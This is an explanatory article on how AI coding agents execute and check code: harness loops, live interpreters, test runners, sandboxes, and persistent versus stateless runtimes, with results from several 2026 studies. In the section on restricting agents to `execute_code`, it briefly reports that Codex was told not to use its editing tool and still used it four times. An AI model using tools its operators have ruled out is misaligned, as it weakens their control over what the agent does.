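# How AI coding agents use live interpreters and sandboxes to execute and check code

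## What happens when a coding agent runs code?

A coding agent is a large language model that works on software in a loop. It reads source code, requests edits and commands, gets the results back as text, and continues until it reports that the task is complete. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Older programming assistants completed a line or a block of code while a person typed, but a coding agent can take on a whole job, such as finding and fixing a bug. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces of such agents, and estimated in *Agentic Much?* that 22% to 29% had adopted one by February 2026.

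A language model can often predict what a function will return by reading its code, but running the function shows what it actually returns, at least for that one input. Letting an agent run code is also risky, because an agent that can run a command to check a program can usually also run one that wipes a disk.

### One pass through the loop

The model only takes in and produces text. A program around it, called the harness, does everything else, including running the code. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists tools, permission boundaries, execution loops and feedback channels among the harness's parts.

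Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's command-line agent runs commands. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools the model can request, a note on file permissions and network access, and the current directory, followed by the user's message. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, a small structured record that in Bolin's example names the tool (`shell`), the command (`cat README.md`, which prints a file) and the directory to run it in. The harness runs the command, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. Bolin calls everything from the user's message to that final message a "turn", which can include hundreds of tool calls.

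Errors go back to the model the same way as any other output. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build their own harness, recommends sending the model a message such as "command not found" and marking the call as failed. The model can then correct the mistake in its next request.

All this takes little code. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built Ark, a small agent for research and teaching. Its loop is 18 lines of Python, including a cap on the number of passes to keep it from running forever. The standing instructions to the model take another 33 lines.

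Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six steps the agent is likely to take when asked to fix failing tests: run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the suite again. The agent runs the suite first to find out what is wrong, then again to check its fix.

### Three ways of running code

Suppose an online shop shows the wrong products on page two of its catalogue, a kind of bug included in Valente's tasks for Ark. An agent could run the code in three ways.

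The agent could write a short script that prints page two and run it with a command in the shell, the text interface through which developers launch programs. The operating system creates a new process for the script, which ends when the script finishes. Files that the script wrote stay on disk, but its variables disappear. The agent gets back whatever the script printed on two channels, standard output for results and standard error for error messages. It also gets an exit status, a whole number that is 0 for success and by convention something else for failure.

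A command can exit with a nonzero status without having failed. The search program `grep` exits with 1 when it finds no match, which may be the desired result. Anthropic's reference for Claude Code's tools lists a few commands for which an exit status of 1 counts as a valid result. The harness treats 1 from any other command as a failure, even from `cmp`, where it only means that two files differ.

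Harnesses also differ in how much shell state they keep between commands. Claude Code runs each command in a separate process and drops environment variables (named settings that programs read when they start) between commands, though it can carry over the current directory. The harness in Anthropic's developer guide keeps one shell process alive, so both environment variables and the current directory persist. A Python script launched from that shell still runs in its own process, so its Python variables are lost when it ends.

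The second way is a live interpreter, or REPL (for "read-eval-print loop"), a running language process that takes a piece of code, evaluates it, prints the result and waits for more. The agent could load the catalogue once, ask for page two, see that it starts with product 12 instead of product 11, and then ask for page three without loading anything again. According to the Python documentation's *Appendix*, when an error occurs, the interpreter prints an error message and a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress at the time, and then returns to its prompt. A program run from a file prints the same trace but exits with a nonzero status. Because a plain interpreter keeps running after each snippet, it has no exit status to report, so the harness has to signal success or failure in some other way.

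Third, the agent could use a test runner, a program that finds the project's tests, runs each one and reports which passed. Agents usually start it with a shell command, so little about the mechanism is new. The difference is that someone has already specified the correct result. When the live interpreter printed "12", the model had to judge whether 12 was right, whereas a test already contains the expected answer, 11, and fails. After a failure, the agent typically receives the test's name, the mismatch and a stack trace.

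The exit status of pytest, a common test runner for Python, shows more than whether the tests passed. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, 0 means that all tests passed, 1 that some failed, and 5 that pytest collected no tests. An agent that only looks for the word "failed" in the output could mistype a filter, run no tests, and conclude that they all passed.

### What a run costs

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often fragments of words, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Executing code uses up some of that space. The definition of Anthropic's shell tool alone adds 325 tokens to a request on recent models. Output takes up more, because whatever a command prints enters the prompt and normally stays there, and the harness sends it again with each later call.

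Bolin concedes that the total data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. But if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, the provider can cache and reuse its earlier work, and the computation needed to run the model grows roughly in proportion to the conversation's length. This is why Codex adds to the end of the prompt and avoids changing earlier parts. If the conversation still gets too long, the harness replaces it with a condensed version, which can lose details.

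Harnesses also cut long output. Claude Code reads back up to 30,000 characters of a command's output by default. The sample code in Anthropic's developer guide keeps only the first 100 lines, which can cut off the summary pytest prints at the end of a test run.

The agent waits for the program to finish and then for the model to respond. A command that needs a typed password would wait indefinitely, so harnesses set time limits. Claude Code gives a command two minutes by default, or up to ten on request, and then normally moves it to the background. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, which runs code on the company's own machines, limits each piece of Python sent to the live interpreter to 90 seconds.

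Valente ran Ark once on each of ten small maintenance jobs in a toy shop application, using the model gpt-5.4-mini. Ark averaged 3,342 tokens, 23.5 seconds and 7.1 tool calls per job, and the whole set cost less than 50 US cents. These numbers are probably close to the minimum, partly because Ark sends only its four most recent steps back to the model. Robbes and colleagues note that in ordinary projects the input often grows to tens of thousands of tokens. The averages also don't separate the tokens and time used to run tests from those used to read files.

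### Why running a test is also a risk

A test suite is a program, so test files can contain anything the language allows, and they normally run with the permissions of whoever started them. Anthropic writes that Claude Code can run any command its user could run. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but it saves no such copy before changing a remote database or a live website.

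Valente tried to reduce the risk by allowing only one test command. When the model requests a test run, Ark always starts `pytest`. This does not restrict what the project's code does once pytest loads it, so a test could still delete a directory or upload a password file. Ark's other precautions matter more here. It works on a temporary copy of the project and asks the user to approve each patch before applying it.

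A sandbox is an environment that limits what running code can read, write, contact or consume. Anthropic's code execution service, for instance, runs code in a container, an isolated environment with one processor, 5 GiB of memory, access to a single working directory and no internet connection. Code in the container can damage the files in that directory, but without internet access it cannot send those files elsewhere or download a missing software package.

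A sandbox may also cover less than a user assumes. Codex's sandbox applies to its built-in shell tool, but third-party tools have to enforce their own limits. As a second safeguard, many harnesses ask a person to confirm tool calls. The MIT Missing Semester lecture notes *Agentic Coding* warn against turning off these confirmations when an agent runs directly on one's own machine, and suggest using a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer) for agents that work unattended.

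### SWE-bench Verified and the resolve rate

Most experiments on whether execution helps need real bugs and an automatic way to grade repairs. SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, takes both from GitHub. Each problem is an issue (a user's report of a bug or missing feature) that developers later resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood at the time, and must write a patch, a list of changes to the files.

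The grader then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. The other tests pass on the original code and must still pass after the patch, which catches repairs that break something else. An issue counts as resolved only if the patch passes both sets. The resolve rate is the share of issues resolved.

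Valente's ten jobs show why the grading tests have to stay hidden. Ark failed two of the jobs even though both patches had passed every test it could see. In one, it had renamed a function but missed some places that used the old name.

SWE-bench Verified is a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a more reliable measure. According to the SWE-bench site, human annotators checked that the descriptions were clear, the tests correct and the tasks solvable. The share of problems solved depends on both the model and the harness. The site's main leaderboard mixes simple loops with systems that make several attempts and review them, so the site has a separate "Bash Only" comparison of the models themselves.

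The benchmark is no longer a good measure of the best models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*). The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also cited contamination, because the issues and their fixes are public and models had been trained on them.

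Contamination is less of a problem when comparing one model with and without a tool on the same issues, because the leak affects both results. But a model that has memorised the official fix gains little from running anything, so contamination could still make execution look less useful than it is.

### A short history, 2023 to 2026

Researchers were feeding execution results back to models before coding agents existed. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), Chen and colleagues had a model write a short program, gave it the results of running that program, including test results where tests existed, and had it revise the code. The researchers fixed the procedure in advance, and the model did not explore a project or choose its own commands.

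In CodeAct, published by Wang and colleagues in 2024, the model acted by writing Python, and an interpreter ran the code and returned the output. Earlier agents had filled in a structured request for one tool at a time. The same year, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-agent around the idea that language models need their own interface, much as people have code editors. They gave the model commands to view part of a file, run searches that returned brief results, and make edits that were immediately checked for syntax errors.

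Products followed in 2025. OpenAI launched the Codex command-line tool in April. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI as tools for delegating work from the terminal. Robbes and colleagues date the start of rapid growth in adoption to March 2025.

Agents have since come to rely somewhat less on the special interfaces. By late 2026, Claude Code still had a dedicated editing tool, but on Mac and Linux it left out its dedicated search tools by default. The model instead searched through the shell with `find` and `grep`, as a programmer would.

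## How does an agent test an assumption in a live interpreter rather than by editing files?

A coding agent often needs a fact that isn't obvious from the source code, such as what a library function returns for an unusual input. It can call the function in a live interpreter and look at the result, or it can edit the files based on its best guess and run the tests to see whether the guess was right. Both routes may produce the same patch, but using the interpreter lets the agent learn the fact before editing and gives a reviewer the call and its output to check, rather than only the edits and test results.

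### One rounding bug, worked both ways

Suppose a firm bills its clients in whole hours and rounds halves up, so 2.5 hours should become 3. The file `billing.py` does the rounding:

```python
def to_whole(x):
    return round(x)
```

A billing function is supposed to round halves up, but it bills a client with 2.5 hours for 2. The agent reads the function and finds nothing wrong because it assumes that Python's `round` also rounds halves up.

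In the interpreter, `round(2.5)` gives 2, so the assumption is false. `round(3.5)` gives 4, which helps show what `round` does instead. Python's standard *decimal* module offers eight rounding rules, and only one, rounding a half to the nearest even number, turns 2.5 into 2 and 3.5 into 4. Amos writes in *How to Round Numbers in Python* that this rule reduces bias in large sets of numbers. If halves always went up, totals would drift upwards.

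The assumption was reasonable in Python 2.7. In *Document round half to even rule for floats*, on Python's issue tracker, Dickinson (2013) explained that `round` rounded halves away from zero in that version, and that Python 3 rounds them to the even neighbour "by design". A model trained on code from both versions could easily confuse the two rules.

The agent can also try out a replacement before it touches a file. It evaluates `Decimal(2.5).quantize(Decimal("1"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)`, which rounds to a whole number with halves going up, and gets 3. Only now does it edit `billing.py`:

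```python
from decimal import Decimal, ROUND_HALF_UP

def to_whole(x):
    return int(Decimal(x).quantize(Decimal("1"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP))
```

Then it runs the project's tests. Not counting reading the file, which both routes require, the agent has made four tool calls: one snippet to find the rule, one to try the replacement, an edit and a test run.

An agent that only edits files and runs tests might take longer. Its first run passes the test for 3.5 but fails the one for 2.5, because the function returns 2 instead of 3. Computers cannot store many decimal fractions exactly, 1.1 among them, so the agent suspects that 2.5 is stored as a slightly smaller number. It changes the line to `round(Decimal(str(x)))`, which would fix that problem, but the test fails with the same numbers because `round` also rounds `Decimal` halves to the nearest even integer. After this second failure, the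 agent suspects the rounding rule and switches to `ROUND_HALF_UP`, and the tests pass. The process takes five tool calls: three test runs and two edits.

The difference of one call is small and depends on whether the model's first guess is right. A model that already knows how `round` works would need three calls if it edited files: a test run, an edit and another test run. It would also need three with the interpreter if it combined both snippets into one. The interpreter mainly helps when the model guesses wrong, because the model can then discard a line of code instead of undoing a faulty edit.

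The file-based approach also depends on the tests including a number that rounds differently under the two rules. Rounding halves up and rounding them to the nearest even number give the same results for 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5. If the project's tests used only such numbers, the faulty function would pass, and the agent wouldn't see the error unless it wrote a better test itself.

### What an agent can find out with a probe

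A snippet like `round(2.5)` is a probe, a short piece of code that the agent runs to learn a fact about the program, with no built-in pass or fail verdict. A useful probe could prove the model wrong. `round(3.5)` alone would have been a poor choice because it returns 4, as the model predicted. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides, gives a similar example about a website whose search returns out-of-date results. The developer suspects the application's cache, which stores earlier results for reuse. The search returns version 41 of a record with the cache on and version 42, the current one, with it off. If it had still returned version 41 with the cache off, the developer would have had to look for another cause. The slides conclude only that the diagnosis has survived a test, not that it has been proven.

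Many questions about a program take one line to answer:

| Question | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What type of value is this? | `type(hours)` | For example `str`, meaning text where the model expected a number |
| How big is this data table? | `table.shape` | The number of rows and columns |
| What arguments does this function take? | `inspect.signature(to_whole)` | `(x)` |
| Which version of a library is installed? | `importlib.metadata.version("pandas")` | A version number |
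| What happens to a negative half? | `to_whole(-2.5)` | -3 |

The agent could look up some of these facts in documentation, but the documentation may describe a different version of the library from the one installed.

`ROUND_HALF_UP` rounds halves away from zero, so -2.5 becomes -3, while a person who takes "up" literally would expect -2. The probe shows how the code rounds a negative number, but it can't establish whether the firm wants a refund of 2.5 hours to count as two hours or three. The agent has to ask or find the firm's rule in writing.

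Trying more inputs on the fixed function can reveal other unexpected results. `to_whole(0.145 * 100)` returns 14, although 0.145 times 100 is 14.5. The multiplication produces 14.499999999999998 before the function receives the number, and Python converts that value to a decimal exactly, error included. The new rounding rule is working correctly here, and the fix would be to use decimals earlier in the calculation. `to_whole(1e30)` raises an error, which the old function did not do, because the decimal module works with 28 digits by default. The agent can leave this alone because billed hours never get that large.

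An agent with only a shell can run the same checks with commands such as `python -c "print(round(2.5), round(3.5))"`. A live interpreter saves time when data is slow to load, because it has to load the data only once.

Agents also use files that look like tests to inspect values in a running program. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models working on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The models used mini-SWE-agent, a small harness whose only tool is a shell, and chose whether and how to test. In the test files of the five models that wrote enough of them to compare, print statements that display a program value, excluding prints of fixed text, outnumbered assertions, which check a condition. This means that much of what looked like testing in these runs was at least partly a way to inspect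 values.

Agents probably test assumptions more often than these counts show. Chen and colleagues recognised test files by name, so they did not count one-line commands or scripts with names like `reproduce.py`. GPT-5.2 wrote a test file for only 2.4% of the issues, but it may have run many snippets that this method would miss.

### When the interpreter's answer is out of date

A live interpreter keeps the code and data it has already loaded. An agent can therefore run follow-up checks without repeating the setup, but the results can come from code that is no longer on disk.

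The Python tutorial explains that, for efficiency, the interpreter imports each module (a file of code that other code can load) only once per session. A second import statement returns the copy already in memory, even if the file has changed since the first import.

Suppose the agent had loaded the faulty rounding function before fixing it, using both `import billing` and `from billing import to_whole`. The first statement makes the function available as `billing.to_whole`, and the second makes it available as plain `to_whole`. After each later action, a call with 2.5 returns the following:

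| Action | `billing.to_whole(2.5)` | `to_whole(2.5)` |
|---|---|---|
| Save the corrected file | 2 | 2 |
| Run both import statements again | 2 | 2 |
| Run `importlib.reload(billing)` | 3 | 2 |
| Run `from billing import to_whole` again | 3 | 3 |

The `reload` function runs the file again and updates the names inside the module. According to the documentation of Python's *importlib*, it does not update references to the old objects held outside the module. The name `to_whole` therefore still refers to the faulty function until the agent repeats the `from` statement. Any other module that imported the function by name also keeps the old version, and the agent may not know which modules did. The fix suggested in the documentation is to use the full name, `billing.to_whole`, which Python looks up again at each call.

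Reloading also leaves some old code in use. Objects created before the reload keep their class's old methods, and if the new version of a file no longer defines a function, the old function stays in the module. This could hide the kind of mistake that Valente's small agent Ark made when it renamed a function and missed some places that used the old name. If the renamed function were `billing.to_whole`, code calling it by that name would still work after a reload but fail in a new process.

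Stale state in the interpreter can make a correct fix look useless, and the agent may then replace good code with something worse. It can also make broken code look fine, which is probably more harmful because the agent has no reason to check it again.

Libraries can also go stale. If the agent upgrades a library during a session, `importlib.metadata.version` reads the new version number from disk while the interpreter keeps running the old code from memory. If the agent creates a module after the interpreter starts, Python may not find it until the agent calls `importlib.invalidate_caches()`.

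### Results that no fresh run reproduces

An agent can also get wrong results without editing any file if it runs snippets in an order that would make no sense in a program. The best evidence on this comes from computational notebooks, which are documents that combine text with blocks of code called cells. All the cells share one interpreter, and the user can run them in any order.

*FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scientist who analyses air pollution. One cell multiplies the sensor readings by a correction factor of 1.8 and overwrites the originals with the results. The scientist later changes the factor to 1.85 and reruns the cell. The readings already include the first correction, so they have now been multiplied by 3.33 (1.8 × 1.85), and the chart shows unhealthy air even if the scientist redraws it. Running the notebook from top to bottom could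 not produce that chart.

Deleting a cell does not undo its effects either. *Plainbook* (2026) describes how they persist in the notebook's variables as "hidden state", with no code left to explain them. A coding agent can create the same problem in a live interpreter if it defines a helper function, forgets about it, and later writes a file that depends on it.

Freund and colleagues checked 61 notebooks from Kaggle, a data science competition site, and their software flagged 203 cells as unsafe to rerun. For 126 of these (62%), rerunning either the flagged cell and everything below it, or an earlier cell whose input the flagged cell had overwritten, changed a visible result. For another 21%, rerunning changed the notebook's variables but no visible result. Only 5% were false alarms.

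These numbers do not show how often coding agents have the problem. An agent has one advantage over a person with a notebook because the harness normally records every snippet in the order it ran. But the model still has to work out from that record which values are out of date, and in a long session the harness may have condensed the record and dropped the relevant snippet.

### Saving the code and running it in a new process

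The standard remedy is to save the code to a file and run it in a new process. A new process starts without variables from earlier snippets and loads each module from disk, so nothing left in the old interpreter's memory can affect the result. Running the tests is enough for the rounding fix, because the test runner starts as a separate process and reads the corrected `billing.py`.

Restarting the interpreter does not undo changes the agent made to files, databases and installed packages during the session. If the program depends on a data file that the agent created from the interpreter and forgot about, it will work on that machine but fail on a colleague's. Only a run on a clean copy of the project would reveal the missing file.

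Freund and colleagues note that rerunning a full notebook can also be slow, taking minutes to hours if it loads a large dataset or trains a model. Their FlowBook software avoids most full runs by recording what each cell reads and writes. It blocks a cell that overwrites its own input or data that an earlier cell has read, and it marks results that may be out of date. With FlowBook, the scientist in the example would have to put the corrected readings in a new column, so a second run would replace the first correction instead of adding to it. The checks add a median of 26 milliseconds per cell. An AI repair agent fixed all 203 flagged cells with small edits, which suggests that it is easy to adopt the habit of giving each result a new name and leaving the input unchanged.

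*Plainbook* is stricter and runs cells only in order, each starting from the state the previous cell left. It saves intermediate states so that it does not have to start from the beginning every time.

If an agent reruns a script that sends an email or charges a customer's card, the script will do so again. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) addresses this problem for an agent in which the model's output is the program that controls the next step, and each new step evaluates the earlier program text again. The paper introduces SPELL, a language in which only the last expression of a program can affect the outside world, so earlier actions do not repeat. SPELL also starts each nested program with fresh variables, because a model cannot reliably predict what a program will do if it inherits values that the model cannot see. Ordinary Python has neither protection,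 so an agent working in Python has to keep code with outside effects separate from the calculations that it reruns.

### What files do better

A file outlasts the session, unlike an interpreter's variables, and a version control system such as Git can record who changed it, when, and how. Reviewers can then read the diff, which lists the lines that changed. For the rounding fix, the diff contains a new import and a changed `return` line. A transcript of the interpreter session would also include every check the agent ran, so reviewers would have to work out which snippets ended up in the program.

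UT Austin recommends that people decide what evidence they will accept before the agent edits anything, then read the diff together with that evidence before they approve the work. This is hard if the only evidence is a value an interpreter printed an hour ago, after running dozens of other snippets. A reviewer can run the check again if the agent saved it in a file and gave the command to run it.

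A saved test can also catch later mistakes. The agent's probe showed that `round(2.5)` gives 2. A test that expects `to_whole(2.5)` to equal 3 will fail if someone changes the function back to plain `round`, perhaps because the decimal version looks too complicated. Turning the probe into a test takes one line, but the agent has to choose an expected answer, which may be wrong.

Some developers want an agent to work in a live session but still save useful code. Health Samurai's *Coding Agent*, a post on a software company's blog, describes a prototype with a single tool, which runs JavaScript or TypeScript. When the model repeatedly writes the same code, it saves the code to a project file and loads it into the running session. Later calls look up the function in a shared table, much as calls to `billing.to_whole` do in Python, so they should normally get the newest version. The post argues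 reasonably that code is easier to combine than a fixed set of tools, but it gives one worked example and no measurements.

### Restricting an agent to a code-execution tool

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) measured the effect of making an agent do everything by running code. Earlier results were mixed. In 2024, SWE-agent's special commands for viewing and editing files raised its score by 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell, but mini-SWE-agent later solved more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified with only a shell.

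The researchers tested Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) with three sets of tools. The first was the agent's normal set. The second had a shell and read-only tools for browsing files, but no editing tools. The third had only `execute_code`, which ran Python and shell commands in an interpreter that kept its variables between calls, so the agent had to write a script even to change one line of a file.

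Each agent attempted every task three times with each set. There were 100 SWE-bench issues and 93 new computation tasks in areas such as data processing and machine learning, where the agent had to produce a correct output file. The researchers removed the projects' version history so that the agents could not look up the official fix.

The table compares `execute_code` with the cheaper of the other two sets, which was the shell set for computation and the normal set for SWE-bench. Costs are based on token counts and list prices, adjusted for caching.

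| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | -24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | -6.7% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | -1.7 points | +14.4% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench | Codex | +0.3 points | -19.9% |

None of the differences in pass rate was statistically significant. Depending on the agent and the type of task, 74% to 95% of tasks had the same outcome in all nine attempts, so the choice of tools made no difference to the outcome of most tasks.

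On SWE-bench, Claude Code cost more with `execute_code` than with its normal tools, partly because it produced 40% more output tokens. The token gap was larger on issues that needed more editing, as one would expect if writing a script for each edit takes more text than using an editing tool. The cost difference shrank from 14.4% to 4.1% on issues that the agent usually solved with all three tool sets, so long failed attempts accounted for much of the extra cost.

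Codex cost less to run on the same issues because it read less text. It made about 17 tool calls per attempt instead of 23, since one script could do several lookups, and its scripts also limited very long outputs. In one attempt on a Django issue, a broad keyword search with the normal tools returned the maximum of about 40,000 characters, while a narrower search through `execute_code` returned 1,514.

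The results suggest that these two models could work about as well through an interpreter as through dedicated file tools, and that which option costs less depends on the agent and the task. The experiment does not measure the value of running code, because the agents could run code with all three tool sets. It also does not compare testing an assumption in a live interpreter with testing it by editing files, because an agent with only `execute_code` still had to change the project's files to fix a SWE-bench issue and could start new processes through the shell.

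The Codex results are somewhat less certain than those for Claude Code. Codex had no setting to switch off its editing tool, so Yang and colleagues could only instruct the model not to use it. The model mostly complied. In one set of SWE-bench runs, it used the tool 4 times under the `execute_code` restriction, compared with 344 times with the normal set of tools. Yang and colleagues expected much of the saving to disappear if the interpreter did not keep variables between calls, but they did not test that.

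## What changes when the interpreter forgets its variables between steps?

Yang and colleagues ran their `execute_code` experiment in a persistent runtime, an interpreter that keeps the agent's variables, imported libraries and function definitions between steps. Other harnesses use a stateless runtime, which starts each step without them. Files on disk survive in both, as does the transcript that the harness sends to the model.

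Suppose an agent is investigating an error in a shop's monthly report, and the sales table takes 40 seconds to load. In a persistent runtime, the agent can load the table into a variable called `sales` in one step and check its dimensions with `sales.shape` in the next. In a stateless runtime, the second step fails with a `NameError` because `sales` is no longer defined. The agent has to load the table again, copy the numbers it needs from the transcript, or save intermediate results to a file for later steps.

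### The case for starting clean

Clearing the variables costs time and repeated code, but it rules out stale values in memory, because every step starts with an empty interpreter.

Starting clean also makes the harness simpler. mini-SWE-agent runs every shell command in a new process, so its developers can move the agent into a sandbox by replacing only the function that starts a process on the computer with one that starts it in a container. Its *FAQ* describes the problems with shell sessions that stay open. The harness could not reliably tell when a command had finished, a bad command could kill the session, and interrupting a command could corrupt the output of later ones. The drawback of using separate processes is that the agent has to repeat settings such as the current directory in every command, though some models do this without being told.

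These problems mostly affect shells. A Jupyter kernel, the interpreter behind many notebooks, reports when a piece of code has finished, but it can still crash and lose every variable.

mini-SWE-agent's high score on SWE-bench Verified shows that an agent can fix many bugs without an interpreter that remembers anything. The project's files already hold most of what the agent needs to keep. Persistent variables probably matter more when an agent gathers data over many steps.

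### What current models gain from persistent variables

*I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a harness on 240 tasks, such as finding a meeting time or the cheapest way to buy a shopping list from several stores. The models wrote Python programs that called simulated services. One version ran each program in a fresh environment. The other kept the variables and ran the code statement by statement, so results computed before an error were still available after it. The researchers did not retrain the models for either version.

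The full system also let models look up tool descriptions on demand and added notes about past errors to those descriptions. The clearest evidence on persistence therefore comes from a comparison that switched each feature on and off separately. With GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, keeping the variables raised the average pass rate in all eight matched pairs, by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points. Several gains were within the normal variation between runs, but their consistent direction suggests a small benefit.

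The models used the saved variables. When the researchers reran GPT-5.4's code snippets in an empty interpreter, 61% failed because a variable, import or function was missing. Across three models, keeping the variables also reduced calls to the simulated services by 19% to 40%. The reduction was largest when a user asked a follow-up question, such as which meeting times would open up if one person dropped out. The full system needed 4 to 8 calls to answer, compared with 27 to 31 in a fresh environment.

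Keeping variables between steps did not save tokens by itself. With both extra features off, GPT-5.4 mini used 129,000 tokens per task when the harness kept variables and 72,000 when it cleared them. The totals were nearly equal, at about 26,000 and 24,000, when each piece of text was counted only once. The gap probably arose because a model that can build on earlier work takes more small steps, and the harness resends the transcript at each one. Most of the full system's token savings came from looking up tool descriptions only when needed.

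Some models did slightly better without persistence. Mao and colleagues compared their full system with the plain stateless version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 80.6% of tasks with the full system and 83.9% with the stateless one. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 82.9% and 84.2%, respectively.

Clearing variables between steps can cause many errors. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes an agent that tests hypotheses by analysing data in Python. Stateless execution produced 1,213 errors, mainly from undefined variables and conflicting definitions, compared with 91 in a persistent Jupyter kernel. The difference suggests that the model often wrote code as if its earlier variables still existed. It does not show that the persistent kernel led to better final analyses, because an agent can often recover from a `NameError` by defining the variable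 again.

### Training for one runtime and working in the other

In a 2026 experiment, researchers tested what happens when an agent learns to work in one type of runtime and then has to use the other. The main task was a version of the knapsack problem, in which the agent chooses the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each instance had 40 to 65 items with meaningless names, and the agent had to call a tool to see an item's weight, value and class. Only four classes were allowed, and the agent had to try taking items to find out which ones. It could not put an item back. The score was the total value of the chosen items divided by the best possible value.

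To do well, the agent needed a record of the items it had inspected. A persistent runtime keeps that record in a variable, but in a stateless runtime the agent has to print the record or rebuild it.

For training data, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash solve the same instances in both runtimes, and kept 1,000 instances for which both transcripts passed their quality checks. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the persistent transcripts and another on the stateless ones, and ran each copy in both runtimes on 25 new instances. They capped the agent's tool calls at either 80 or 25 per step.

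| Trained in | Run in | Score with 80 calls per step | Score with 25 calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |

With 80 calls, the agent trained in the persistent runtime still did fairly well when the harness cleared its variables, but it used 4.4 times as many tokens (about 162,000 per instance instead of 37,000). With 25 calls, it failed almost completely.

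The researchers measured this with a "runtime gap", which is the agent's score in the persistent runtime minus its score in the stateless one. Using the scores to three decimal places:

- With 80 calls per step, the gap is 0.766 − 0.615 = 0.151.
- With 25 calls per step, the gap is 0.662 − 0.075 = 0.587.
- The gap therefore grows by 0.587 − 0.151 = 0.436.

The lower cap reduced the score in both runtimes, but by about 0.44 more in the stateless one. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is 0.22 to 0.65, so the drop was fairly clearly larger there, though how much larger is uncertain.

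The agent trained in the stateless runtime also did better in that runtime. With 80 calls, its score fell from 0.51 to 0.23 when the harness kept its variables between steps. Persistent variables therefore don't always help, and some of the loss in both directions probably comes from running an agent in a runtime it wasn't trained in.

### How the reset traps the agent in a loop

The agent trained in the persistent runtime usually began by trying to inspect every item in one step. In simplified form, its code looked like this:

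```python
records = {}
for item in list_items():
    records[item] = inspect(item)
```

Suppose there are 50 items and the cap is 25 calls. Listing the items takes one call, so the loop inspects 24 items before the harness stops it. In a persistent runtime, `records` still contains those 24 items, and the agent can continue with the next one. In a stateless runtime, `records` no longer exists. If the agent reruns the loop, it inspects the same 24 items and stops at the same place. With a cap of 80, the whole loop fits into one step.

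In the transcripts, the agent with 25 calls per step started over after 84% of interruptions in the stateless runtime and after none in the persistent one. In the stateless runtime, it averaged 681 inspection calls per instance but saw only 2.1 new items after the first step. In the persistent runtime, it made only 89 inspection calls in total and saw 13.2 new items after the first step. The stateless runs reached the 40-step limit on 23 of the 25 instances.

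The agent could have scored much higher, 0.71, with only the items it had inspected if it had known exactly which classes were allowed. But the repeated inspections used up the calls it needed to take items.

In the stateless runtime, the agent's score on 20 of the instances stayed below 0.1 even with a limit of 160 steps. Keeping the variables only after interrupted steps closed just 17% of the gap to the persistent runtime. Also telling the agent which variables had survived reduced how often it started over after an interruption from 86% to 31%, but did not improve its score. The rest of the prompt still described a runtime that cleared everything, which may have confused the agent.

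The lower cap had no clear effect on the gap in two other tasks, finding a path through a hidden network and working out a hidden mathematical rule. The agent made fewer calls per step in these tasks, so a cap of 25 would have interrupted only 4% of its steps in the path task and none in the rule task, compared with 53% in the stateless knapsack runs. It still scored lower on both tasks in the stateless runtime, such as 0.41 instead of 0.69 in the rule task with 80 calls.

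The knapsack result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the gap also grew in a second set of runs and when the researchers repeated the training with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But these are all small models, the tasks are artificial puzzles, and each score in the table comes from one run on each of 25 instances. The researchers also changed the prompt's instructions and examples along with the runtime, so the scores do not isolate the effect of clearing variables. The stateless training transcripts were about 2.3 times as long as the persistent ones, and training cut some of them short, which may partly explain the low scores of the agent trained on them.

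Larger models that have not been fine-tuned for one runtime probably adapt much better, given the differences of only a few points that Mao and colleagues found. The risk is greater for developers who fine-tune their own agents. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) reports tests in 16 environments where the interface changed slightly but the task stayed the same. In several environments, agents fine-tuned on transcripts of the task did much worse after the change, while other agents were often more stable.

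A coding agent could avoid the trap by writing each result to a file immediately. The file would survive the interruption and the reset, so the next step could continue from the last saved item. The fine-tuned agent had not learned to do this.

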